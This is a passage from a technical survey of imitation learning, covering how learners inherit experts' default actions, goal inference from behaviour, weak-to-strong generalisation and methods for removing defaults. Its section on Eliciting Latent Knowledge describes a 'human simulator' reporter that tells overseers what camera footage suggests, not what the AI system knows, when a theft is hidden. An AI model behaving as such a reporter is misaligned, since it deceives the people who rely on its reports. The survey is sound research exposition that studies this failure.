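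In Craftax, adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the agent on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and transplanted the changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to match the fine-tuned copies. The researchers interpret these weights as reflexes for particular goals, because they found no general mechanism that they could redirect to a new goal. A default might be stored in the same way, as a direct link from a bare view to the action "right", with no representation of a goal. Probes for the goal would then fail to detect even a strong default.

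*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* describes an agent that learned to follow an expert bot. Researchers trained a classifier to tell from the agent's memory whether the bot was present, and it relied on a few units, which they called social neurons. They then replaced those units with random values to test how much the classifier depended on them. This ablation stopped too early, because changing the units might not have affected the agent's movements. It is also not very surprising that the agent's memory contained this information, since its training included an extra objective of predicting where its partner was.

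The agents in this section learned in different ways:

| Agent | Training | Method of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| "Bob" language models | Imitation of planted errors | Probes |
| Cloned annotators | Imitation of a script | Probes |
| Subgoal predictors | Imitation of privileged experts | Probes, steering |
| Hidden-rule agent | Imitation, then rewards | Sparse autoencoder |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General language-model training | Probes |
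| Cheese-seeking agent | Rewards | Resampling, edits, steering |
| Craftax agent | Rewards | Probes, steering, weight transplants |
| Bot-following agent | Rewards, with an expert as partner | Probe, ablation |

The subgoal predictors are the only imitators here whose behaviour researchers changed by intervening on their internal activations, and their experts had no default action. The closest researchers have come to changing an inherited default is intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features, whose origin in training is unknown.

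### How an intervention would test a default

For the maze learner, the signal to change is the one that marks the goal as hidden. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect activations from steps with the goal hidden and steps with it in view, matched for the walls and the learner's previous move.
2. Subtract the average for visible goals from the average for hidden ones. Call the difference $u$.
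3. Add $u$ while the green square is in view on the left. If the default depends on this signal, the learner should now tend to go right.
4. Subtract $u$ while the square is hidden. The learner should go right less often.
5. Repeat both changes with random vectors of the same length.

Suppose step 3 raises the probability of "right" from 4% to 65%, while random vectors raise it to 8%. This would show that the signal helps switch the default on, but not where the default came from. Comparing twin learners whose experts differed only in their default can test whether it came from the expert. If it did, the same procedure should make the twin that learned "left" go left, even when the square is in view on the right.

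A different change to the activations would explain why a learner at the junction goes right even though its network encodes the square's location. The researcher replaces the activations' component along the probe's direction with its value from an episode where the square was on the other side. If the probability of going right changes, the policy uses the location but the default outweighs it. If it doesn't, the policy may not use the location, or it may get the location by another route through the network, as the cheese-seeking agent shows is possible.

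The random vectors in step 5 matter more for a default than for most habits. A large enough change in any direction takes the activations outside their range in training. The output may then drift towards "right", the most common label in the maze data, so even a random vector could seem to switch the default on.

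## Whether a learner can tell a default from a goal

Suppose a person instead of a program labels the maze and, like the program, answers "right" whenever no green square is in view. Two explanations fit every label. The person may have an arbitrary habit of searching to the right, or may want to be on the right-hand side of the maze and collect green squares only when one is visible.

A cloned learner can copy an action without determining whether it was a default or a goal. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to know what the person was trying to do, perhaps to build a robot that does it better. If the engineer mistakes the default for the goal, the robot may stop by the east wall and ignore the green square.

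Placing a wall to the person's right, with a way round it that starts by going up, seems to separate a default from a goal. Someone who wants to be further right should take the detour, while someone with a habit of pressing "right" may push against the wall. But this test assumes that the person plans competently, because a bad planner who wants to be further right could push against the wall too.

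### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

This difficulty is general, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue. They describe a person by two things: a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, habits and mistakes. The person's behaviour is then

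$$\pi = p(R)$$

The argument assumes the observer already knows $\pi$, what the person would do in every state, so watching longer would add no information.

Its first premise is that behaviour constrains only the pair. Any $p$ and $R$ that together produce $\pi$ fit the evidence equally well.

The second premise is that a great many pairs do so. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs $\pi$. Here are five pairs that fit the person in the maze:

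| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Reaching the green square | Takes the shortest path if the square is in view, otherwise goes right |
| Zero for everything | Does what the person does, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
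| Avoiding the green square | The first planner with its aim reversed |

An observer who cannot choose among such pairs also cannot safely help the person. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a helper adopts, some reward function makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

The third premise concerns Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces $\pi$, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The second, third and fourth pairs in the table add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest explanations. The fifth pair is about as long as the first, since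 it only flips two signs. A learner therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants the green square from one who wants to avoid it.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. The final step is a conjecture that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how messy human biases are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a person would have to include many such details.

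That step is less convincing for a scripted expert. The maze program is a path search with one fallback line, so its true description may be as short as any other. Choosing the shortest description would then produce a tie instead of a wrong answer, though one of the tied descriptions would still give the program the opposite goal.

### What would break the tie

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann reject proposals for better measures of simplicity. Counting running time does not help, because the planner-reward pair with zero reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but an observer could get around this by splitting the states into two groups and using a different degenerate pair for each.

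Looking inside the agent is more promising than watching its behavior alone. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose because he seems confident. She makes the same call either way, but the calculation behind it differs. An engineer can read the fallback branch in the maze program's code, but with a person or a trained network, someone first has to work out what the internal signals represent.

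The theorem rules out inferring an expert's goals from behaviour alone, so the main reply is to assume something about the expert. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. One example is that nobody wants to push against a wall for twenty steps. People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. The theorem does not establish how few of them an observer needs.

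### Learning the demonstrator's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a few modest assumptions go. They considered three:

- The demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal.
- The observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks.

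The first assumption is not enough by itself, because a demonstrator who consistently pursues the opposite goal with a reversed planner also satisfies it. Shah and colleagues therefore combined it with one of the others. For the maze, the third assumption would mean asking the person to find the green square, recording that they go right on bare floor, and then allowing for this habit when inferring an unknown target.

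Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. In the version where some rewards were known, they first trained the network to reproduce the demonstrator's choices, then froze it and adjusted the unknown rewards until its output matched the remaining demonstrations. In the other version, they trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

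The demonstrators were programs in random 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Five had a bias. Two discounted the future too steeply, one of them anticipating its own temptations (the "sophisticated" one) and the other not (the "naive" one). A myopic one planned only a few steps ahead, and the last two were over- and underconfident about where their moves would take them. There was also an optimal demonstrator, and a noisy version of all six. The researchers then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured the share of the maximum true reward that this earned, in percent:

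| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisy | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, start near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming a wrong model. The results in the last column required starting from the assumption of near-optimality. Without it, the same procedure earned 2.6% on average, about what one would expect from the tie between a goal and its opposite.

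Shah and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic, because the neural planner was inexact. With an exact planner and an optimal demonstrator, they recovered 98.1% of the reward. But the exact planner's advantage depended on the demonstrator. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, it recovered only 71.9%, less than either learning method.

None of these demonstrators had a default action for when the goal was unseen. The myopic one comes closest, since it can miss the best reward by not looking far enough ahead. Learning its bias brought no gain here, probably because a reward the demonstrator never considers does not affect its actions. Likewise, an observer may learn from labels of "right" on bare floor that the person has a habit, but not where the green square was.

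### Recognising a goal despite a habit

The goal-recognition method *GRAIL* asks for less. Instead of inferring a reward from scratch, it picks one goal from a list. It trains a separate policy $\pi_g$ for each candidate goal $g$, using demonstrations that someone has already sorted by goal, and then scores a newly observed path of $T$ actions against each policy:

$$S_g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

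The recogniser picks the goal with the highest score. Because each policy reproduces the demonstrator's habits, a habit need not count as evidence of a goal. In the corridor, a recogniser that assumes agents walk straight to their goals would infer from the default-right expert's first step that the goal is on the right. Two policies cloned from that expert, one for each end, would both predict "right" until the expert reached cell 9, provided their input included its previous move. Their scores would tie until then, which is correct because the expert does not yet know where the goal is.

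Besides the biased shortest paths described earlier, the experiments included demonstrators that made needless turns before every action. With these demonstrators, six candidate goals and the first 30% of the path visible, the behaviour-cloning version reached an F1 score of 0.84 (1 is perfect), against 0.57 for a recogniser that learns each goal's policy from rewards. When the demonstrators took clean shortest paths, the behaviour-cloning version scored lower than the other recogniser, 0.79 against 0.87. Results varied considerably over the ten runs.

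The sorted demonstrations serve as a normative assumption here, much like the known rewards in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. The list of candidates is also an assumption, because the method can detect that the person wanted to be on the right-hand side only if someone has added "be on the right-hand side" to the list.

### The human simulator

In the cases so far, the learner knows no more than its expert. When it knows more, the best prediction of the expert's label can differ from the best answer.

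*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on people's answers in cases simple enough for people to judge.

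Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's inferences into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is there, and the simulator answers "yes".

When the labellers make no mistakes, the simulator and the translator have the same loss, so the data cannot separate them. Labelling mistakes give the simulator a lower loss. Suppose people answer 20 of 1,000 training questions wrongly, and each reporter gives 99% probability to its chosen answer. The simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels, so its average loss is about 0.01. The translator answers every question correctly, so it disagrees with 20 of the labels and its average loss is about 0.10. Training to reduce the loss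 therefore pushes towards the simulator.

A default works like a labeller's mistake whenever the learner sees more than the labeller. Suppose the maze learner has a second camera that shows the green square on the left, but the person labelling the steps sees only bare floor and still labels the step "right". A learner that heads for the square would go left and contradict the label, while one that models what the person can see would match every label. The language models fine-tuned to err for "Bob" show that a network can output a labeller's error while still encoding the correct answer.

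Christiano and colleagues present the simulator as a failure that a training method must rule out, but they don't claim that training usually produces it. Ruling it out is hard even in theory. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers a person would find plausible, which makes its answers vary more without making them more honest.

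### Students that outperform their supervisors

Experiments on "weak-to-strong generalisation" are the main evidence against the fear that learners simply reproduce their labellers. For Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

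$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student when it trains on true labels. In one of the image experiments, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 41.5% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

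The students still copied errors from their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, they share errors on at least 15% of all questions. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data should learn to imitate the supervisor's labels perfectly.

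On the language tasks, adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap. This helps only if the student already makes good predictions, which the language students could do because of pretraining, but a maze learner that starts from random weights cannot.

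### Systematic errors

Burns and colleagues found that the amount of copying depended on the kind of error, using simple classifiers that read a language model's internal features. When the supervisor used only some of the features and the student had all of them, the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and barely improved on it. When the researchers instead randomly flipped true labels until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, students were far more accurate than their labels. In a third test, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it removed the noise and kept the systematic error.

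The researchers also planted errors by rule, flipping the labels of the longest questions. Students picked up these mistakes much faster than those of a real weak model. In the most extreme test, every question included the supervisor's answer, and average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

Like the errors taught to the "Bob" models, these planted labels are not defaults, so the experiments are relevant to inherited defaults but don't test them directly. Still, the labels closely resemble the maze program's default where it matters. The learner's input shows at every step whether a green square is in view, so that default is about as easy to imitate as an error can be.

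Later theory points the same way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* is one of several analyses that tie the student's gain to its "misfit", the discrepancy between its predictions and the supervisor's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic relation as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \leq \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

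A learner that matches every default label has no misfit on those steps, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement there. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can outperform its teacher in simple models. It can correct for the teacher's overfitting, have inductive biases that suit the task better, or combine easy features from the teacher with harder ones from its own pretraining. Goel and colleagues likewise investigate knowledge that the student has and the supervisor lacks as the source of the gains. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies systematically biased teachers and data, and finds conditions in which the student loses its advantage, along with a remedy.

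The most exact account of which errors pass on comes from Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. It covers linear learners and squared error. For a student that finds the closest fit to the labels among the functions it can represent, the error is

$$A + \lVert P e \rVert^2$$

where $e$ is the supervisor's error as a function of the input, $P$ keeps the part of it that the student can represent, and $A$ is the error that would remain with true labels. In two of their examples the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A student with a feature for "no green square in view" can represent an error that is constant on exactly those steps, so it inherits that error in full.

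Li and Cai also prove a narrower result related to Armstrong and Mindermann's. They construct two possible ground truths under which the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but a student does better than its supervisor under one and worse under the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which ground truth holds, but some correct labels can.

If moves in the corridor are coded as 1 for right and −1 for left, the default-right expert labels the first step 1 in every episode. Suppose someone who knows where the goal is supplies the correct first moves. An average of about 0 would mean that the goals were evenly split and that the expert's preference for going right had no basis in where they were. An average of 0.8 would mean that 90% of the goals were on the right and that going right first was a sensible bet. Neither average would show whether a human expert simply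 likes being on the right, because whoever supplied the correct moves had already assumed what the goal was.

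## Ways to keep a default out of the policy

To remove a default, a designer has to change the labels, the expert, the training objective or the way training treats different demonstrators. More data from the same expert does not remove it, because the expert repeats the same convention, and on-policy labelling only extends that convention to more situations.

### What on-policy labelling improves

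On-policy labelling does not close an imitation gap either. In Corners, a task from *RAIL*, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a target corner, which changes at random between episodes. The teacher knows which corner is the target, but the student sees only its own position and previous move. A student cloned from recordings succeeded in 24% of episodes, about what it would achieve by picking one corner at random and never trying another. DAgger raised this to 38%. In another task, CollectHealth, DAgger raised success from 28% to 84%, so fixing covariate shift can help a lot even when the teacher knows more. When students had the teacher's observations, every imitation method came close to the teacher's performance.

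Language models show a similar limit. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) studies teachers that can read a solution while correcting a student's attempt at a problem. As the attempt gets longer, it can drift from anything the teacher would have written, and the teacher's corrections can then pull the student towards "locally unsupported states".

What on-policy labelling can do is reduce how much of the expert the learner has to copy. Viano and colleagues start from an identity for the difference in return between an expert $E$ and a learner $\pi$:

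$$J(E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x_h \sim \pi}\left[Q_h^E(x_h, a^E) - Q_h^E(x_h, a^\pi)\right]$$

Here $x_h$ is the situation the learner reaches at step $h$, $a^E$ and $a^\pi$ are the expert's and the learner's actions there, and $Q_h^E(x,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then letting the expert take over. Departing from the expert's action matters only if it lowers this value.

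Their algorithm, OVI, is not given rewards or the expert's value function, $Q^E$, so it searches a set of candidate value functions that includes $Q^E$. For each step of the episode, it finds the candidate that scores the expert's labels highest relative to the learner's choices, then shifts the learner towards the actions that this candidate scores highly, and repeats. The learner must be able to represent $Q^E$ but need not be able to represent the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues prove that recordings alone are not enough to learn efficiently under this assumption.

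In four control tasks, the expert's network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners' networks had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units and worse as the network shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2. In an artificial task with very many equally good policies, OVI learned the task without learning the expert's choices between equally good actions. Its return approached the expert's faster than DAgger's did, although its behaviour never came to resemble the expert's.

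A default is harder to drop than a tie-break. In the corridor, the default-right expert needs 19 steps on average from cell 0. If the learner steps left first and the expert then takes over, the average is 21, because the expert walks straight back. $Q^E$ therefore favours "right", even though going left and staying with that choice would be just as good. In the open room, "right" and "up" both leave the expert five steps from the green square, so $Q^E$ gives no reason to copy its tie-break. These experiments did not test a hidden goal, because the expert and learner saw the same full state.

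### Leaving default labels out

The most direct change to the labels is to mask the defaults, which means excluding them from the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_j m_j \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid o_j)}{\sum_j m_j}$$

The mask $m_j$ is 0 where the expert used its default and 1 elsewhere. The maze program could record this with one extra line in its fallback branch. For human demonstrators, a designer would have to reconstruct what each person had seen and could infer. Filtering null actions is a crude version of masking, since it selects labels by the action and not by the reason for it. The masked steps should stay in the learner's input, so that a learner with memory still has a record of where it has been.

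Masking removes the default labels, so the learner's behavior on bare floor depends on the labels that remain. The corridor learner without memory had 18 "right" and 17 "left" labels for an empty view. The expert gave the "left" labels after seeing that the right end was empty, so only the "right" labels were defaults. Masking them would leave only "left" labels for an empty view, changing the learner's slight preference for going right into a complete preference for going left.

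A learner with memory can distinguish the way out from the way back, so it can learn the "left" labels without applying them at the start. But nothing in its training determines its first move. It might choose at random or generalise from the way back and go left. Masking every step where the goal is out of view instead would also remove the labels that teach the learner to turn back.

### Randomising the default or recording no preference

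A designer can also keep the steps and replace the fixed default with a random one. The learner's performance then depends on how often the expert makes a new random choice. If the expert chooses between "left" and "right" at every step in the corridor, the learner copies this random behavior and takes 91 steps on average, even if it has memory. If the expert chooses a side once per episode and searches it properly, a learner with memory can copy the whole search. It goes right first in half of its episodes and left first in the rest, and averages 19 steps.

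This average stays at 19 however the goals are split. With 90% of the goals on the left, for example, it is the mean of 26.2 steps for going right first and 11.8 for going left first. Randomising therefore protects against the worst case but can't take advantage of a known imbalance in the goals. The learner also has to sample its first move instead of taking the most probable action, or a small imbalance in the recordings will make it always go the same way first.

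Having the expert choose a direction once per episode works with recordings but fails under ordinary on-policy labelling. The expert may have chosen "left" while the learner is already walking right, and since the learner cannot see the expert's choice, the labels it receives are again half "left" and half "right". To avoid this, the expert could adopt whichever direction the learner took first.

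Recording "no preference" can mean two different things in training. A soft label that gives each of the four moves 25% teaches the learner to move at random, just as a new random label at every step would. Alternatively, the expert can name a set $S$ of acceptable actions, with the loss

$$L = -\ln \sum_{a \in S} \pi(a \mid o)$$

If there is a wall on the right and the other three moves are acceptable, this loss falls to zero once the learner stops moving right, however it divides its probability among the other moves. If all four moves are acceptable, the loss is always zero, just as with masking. Sets of acceptable moves can remove tie-breaks and still teach the learner to avoid walls, but they do not teach it to search. A program can easily return a set, while a person with a joystick can show only one move at a time.

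The closest experimental evidence on random labels comes from the grid tasks of Weihs and colleagues. In one version, the expert gave random labels whenever the agent came close to the goal. This reduced pure imitation's score from 0.96 to 0.05 in the task with walls, and from 0.88 to 0.02 in the task with lava. The experiment does not test a randomised default, because the correct action was clear on those steps, but it shows how much random labels can harm performance if a designer applies them to the wrong steps.

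### Demonstrators who have to search

Another approach is to collect demonstrations that show the learner how to look for a goal. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from human demonstrators but recorded the full images. They then trained a policy with memory on these recordings by ordinary behaviour cloning.

They first tried this in two maze games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. In one, a mouse looks for cheese, and in the other, called heist, the player must also collect keys and open locks. Ordinary demonstrators saw the whole level, while blindfolded ones saw only the area around the player. The blindfolded demonstrators had to explore, so they took 51.6 steps on average to reach the cheese, compared with 28.6 for the ordinary ones.

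The researchers collected 20 demonstrations on each of 200 levels. Both kinds of learner did similarly well on those levels. On new levels, the learner trained on blindfolded demonstrations kept improving during training, while the other got slightly worse. Blindfolded demonstrations are longer and so contain more labels, so the researchers trained another maze policy on 4,600 ordinary demonstrations, which had as many steps as 2,000 blindfolded ones. It still overfitted to the training levels.

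In the second experiment, people steered a robot arm to push a peg into a hole of the same shape. For the blindfolded demonstrators, software covered the hole in the camera image, so they had to find the right angle by trying. The learners trained on a square and a star, with 400 demonstrations of each. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the whole image instead of covering the hole. The table gives success rates in percent:

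| What demonstrators saw | Demonstrations | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 100 | 71 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
| Moderate noise | 96 | 100 | 88 | 96 | 79 |
| Heavy noise | 58 | 46 | 38 | 21 | 54 |
| Hole covered | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

Covering the hole helped even with the shapes used in training, probably because these demonstrators had to correct their own mistakes. Heavy noise made the task too hard for the demonstrators. A designer therefore has to find a suitable blindfold for each task and collect new demonstrations with it.

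Zisselman and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the learner falls short of the best policy for each task. Leaving out constants and a term for the number of demonstrations per task, it grows with

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{I}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of different tasks demonstrated and $I$ is the amount of information about the particular task that the expert uses. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ is the learner's remaining training error, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$ measures how often the expert departs from the best action. Halving $I$ reduces the last term as much as doubling the number of tasks. But an expert that always went right would use no information about the task at all. Its $I$ would be zero, and it would still be a bad expert because $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$ would be large.

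Blindfolding therefore helps only if the demonstrator responds by searching. A blindfolded maze program would default to "right" more often, and because the recordings contain the full image, many of those labels would be paired with images that clearly show the green square. If every blindfolded human player tried the right-hand passage first, the learner could copy that habit along with the search. Blindfolding closes an imitation gap but does not remove a default from an expert that already sees no more than the learner. *Racing the Clock* (2026) applies a similar idea to an automatic planner, comparing supervision from one that knows the route to an object with supervision from one that has to search room by room.

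### Teachers that the student can follow

If the expert is itself a trained model, a designer can restrict what it learns to use. *RAIL* does this by training the teacher on a representation that the student can also compute:

1. The teacher acts, and the simulator stores what the teacher and the student would each see at every step.
2. Two encoders, one for each kind of observation, learn to turn a matching pair into nearly the same list of numbers and to keep different situations apart. Information that only the teacher has does not help with this, so it tends to drop out.
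3. The teacher's policy learns from rewards, using only these numbers as its input. The encoders stay fixed during this step.
4. The process repeats. After training, the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

Keeping the encoders fixed in step 3 is essential. When the researchers let the rewards change them too, private information returned to the representation, and the student's success rate in *Corners* fell from 100% to 28%. With the full method, a separate network could predict the target corner from the teacher's representation only 25.4% of the time (guessing would give 25%), but it could recover the agent's position every time.

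The table compares the students' success rates in percent. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to look around. An ordinary teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, so it never needs to turn to look. Student-Informed Teacher Training, an earlier method, penalises the teacher for actions that are hard for the student to imitate.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
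|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | 12 | 28 |
| DAgger | 38 | 15 | 84 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37 | 74 | 49 |
| RAIL | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Rewards only, no teacher | 100 | 100 | 78 |

As the last row shows, a student that learned from rewards alone did as well as RAIL in two of the three tasks, so RAIL's main benefit there was avoiding the harm done by an unsuitable teacher. RAIL had a clear advantage in CollectHealth and in a simulated running task, where the student's input was more complex. The method needs a reward, paired observations and a teacher that the designer can train from the beginning, so the teacher cannot be a human demonstrator or a fixed program.

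RAIL replaces a privileged expert with one that sees no more than the student, but such an expert can have conventions of its own. In *Corners*, a good search reaches the first corner in 4 steps and each further corner in 8 more, so it finds the target within 28 steps. The target is equally likely to be in any corner, so the search can start with any of them, but the student will inherit whichever one the teacher settles on. However, the teacher learns this choice by training with rewards, so a default that slowed the search would reduce the teacher's reward. If the target were usually in one corner, training would favor going there first.

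### Lowering the weight of imitation

Some experts are fixed, and the designer can then only change how strongly the learner imitates them. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, combines imitation with learning from rewards and sets the balance separately for each state:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_s\left[w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + (1 - w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s)\right]$$

To find the weight $w(s)$, the learner's network has a second output that trains only by imitation. It estimates how well any learner with the same view could reproduce the expert. The weight is

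$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

where $d(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and those of the second output, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls.

At the start of the corridor, a privileged expert picks one direction with certainty, but the second output can only give each direction a probability of 50%. The divergence between the two is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\alpha = 4$, the weight of imitation is about 0.06, so the learner relies almost entirely on rewards there. Once the goal is in view, the second output can predict the expert's actions, so the learner relies mainly on imitation.

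With this balance, ADVISOR reached the best possible score of 1 on the door task. None of the imitation, reward-based or mixed methods that Weihs and colleagues compared it with scored above 0. In the dark grids where the agent had to switch on the light once, ADVISOR scored 0.45 with walls and 0.80 with lava, compared with 0.11 and 0 for pure imitation.

The gains were smaller in realistic indoor simulators. When the agent had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for training on rewards alone and 76.7% for imitation. When the agent had to find an object, ADVISOR succeeded in 22.7% of episodes after a tenth of the training, compared with 11.1% for rewards alone, but by the end of training it did slightly worse, with 29.9% compared with 31.6%.

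ADVISOR would probably preserve a same-view default, because it weights imitation by how easily the learner can reproduce the expert's action, whether or not that action is useful. The second output can learn to predict "right" on bare floor almost perfectly, so $d(s)$ is close to zero and the weight of imitation is close to 1. The reward then has almost no influence on the steps where the learner needs it.

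A designer who controls the expert could avoid this by randomising the default. The second output cannot predict random moves, so ADVISOR gives imitation less weight and the learner can discover a search strategy from rewards. The experiment with random labels near the goal supports this, since ADVISOR scored 0.94 with lava and 0.31 with walls, while pure imitation scored 0.02 and 0.05. If the expert instead gave a soft label of 25% for each move, the second output could match it exactly, so ADVISOR would give imitation full weight and teach the learner to move at random.

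### Inferring a reward and pricing exploration

ADVISOR and RAIL both need a reward signal. The method in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, called BIG, is designed to work without one. It first infers from the demonstrations which rewards the expert is probably pursuing. The designer then supplies a prior belief about the penalty for exploring, because an expert that already has the hidden information never demonstrates how to find it. Finally, the agent practises in a simulator and learns the policy that does best given its uncertainty about both the rewards and the hidden information.

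In the paper's maze with two doors, the gold is worth 10, meeting the tiger costs 100, and listening costs 1. If listening always reveals the right door, the expected returns are

$$\text{imitate: } -45\gamma \qquad\qquad \text{listen first: } 10\gamma - 1$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent that imitates averages −42.75 and the one that listens averages 8.5.

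The designer sets the value of listening to a fraction $k$ of the largest reward. At low values of $k$, the agent soon opened a door. As $k$ approached 1, it listened longer and found the gold more often, but at exactly 1 it kept listening forever. In a larger grid maze with image input, middle values of $k$ gave results close to those of a hand-written reward, while with the inferred reward alone, the agent picked its first door at random.

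The method needs a simulator, a prior over the hidden information, a way to describe rewards, and a list of places where exploring is possible. The experiments used the true probabilities for the hidden information instead of learning them. Learning them would be harder in a realistic environment.

BIG could misinterpret a same-view default, because it assumes that the expert knows the hidden information and acts nearly optimally. An expert that walks right when the goal is on the left would seem to want something on the right. The paper gives a related example of an expert that takes an unpleasant route only when a better one is unavailable. A method that ignores whether the better route was available can infer that the expert likes the unpleasant one. For the default-right expert, the designer would need to model what the expert could see, or mask the default labels before inferring the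 reward. The agent could then learn from the remaining labels that the expert wants the green square, and work out in the simulator how to search for it.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people provide the labels, their disagreements contain information that ordinary cloning discards. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use a record of who gave each demonstration to estimate how skilled each person is. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator $i$ acts according to

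$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

where $\pi^*$ is a good policy shared by everyone, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\rho_i(s)$ is the person's skill in state $s$. At a skill of 1, the person follows the good policy exactly, and at 0 the person moves at random. Training fits the policy and all the skills together, without a reward.

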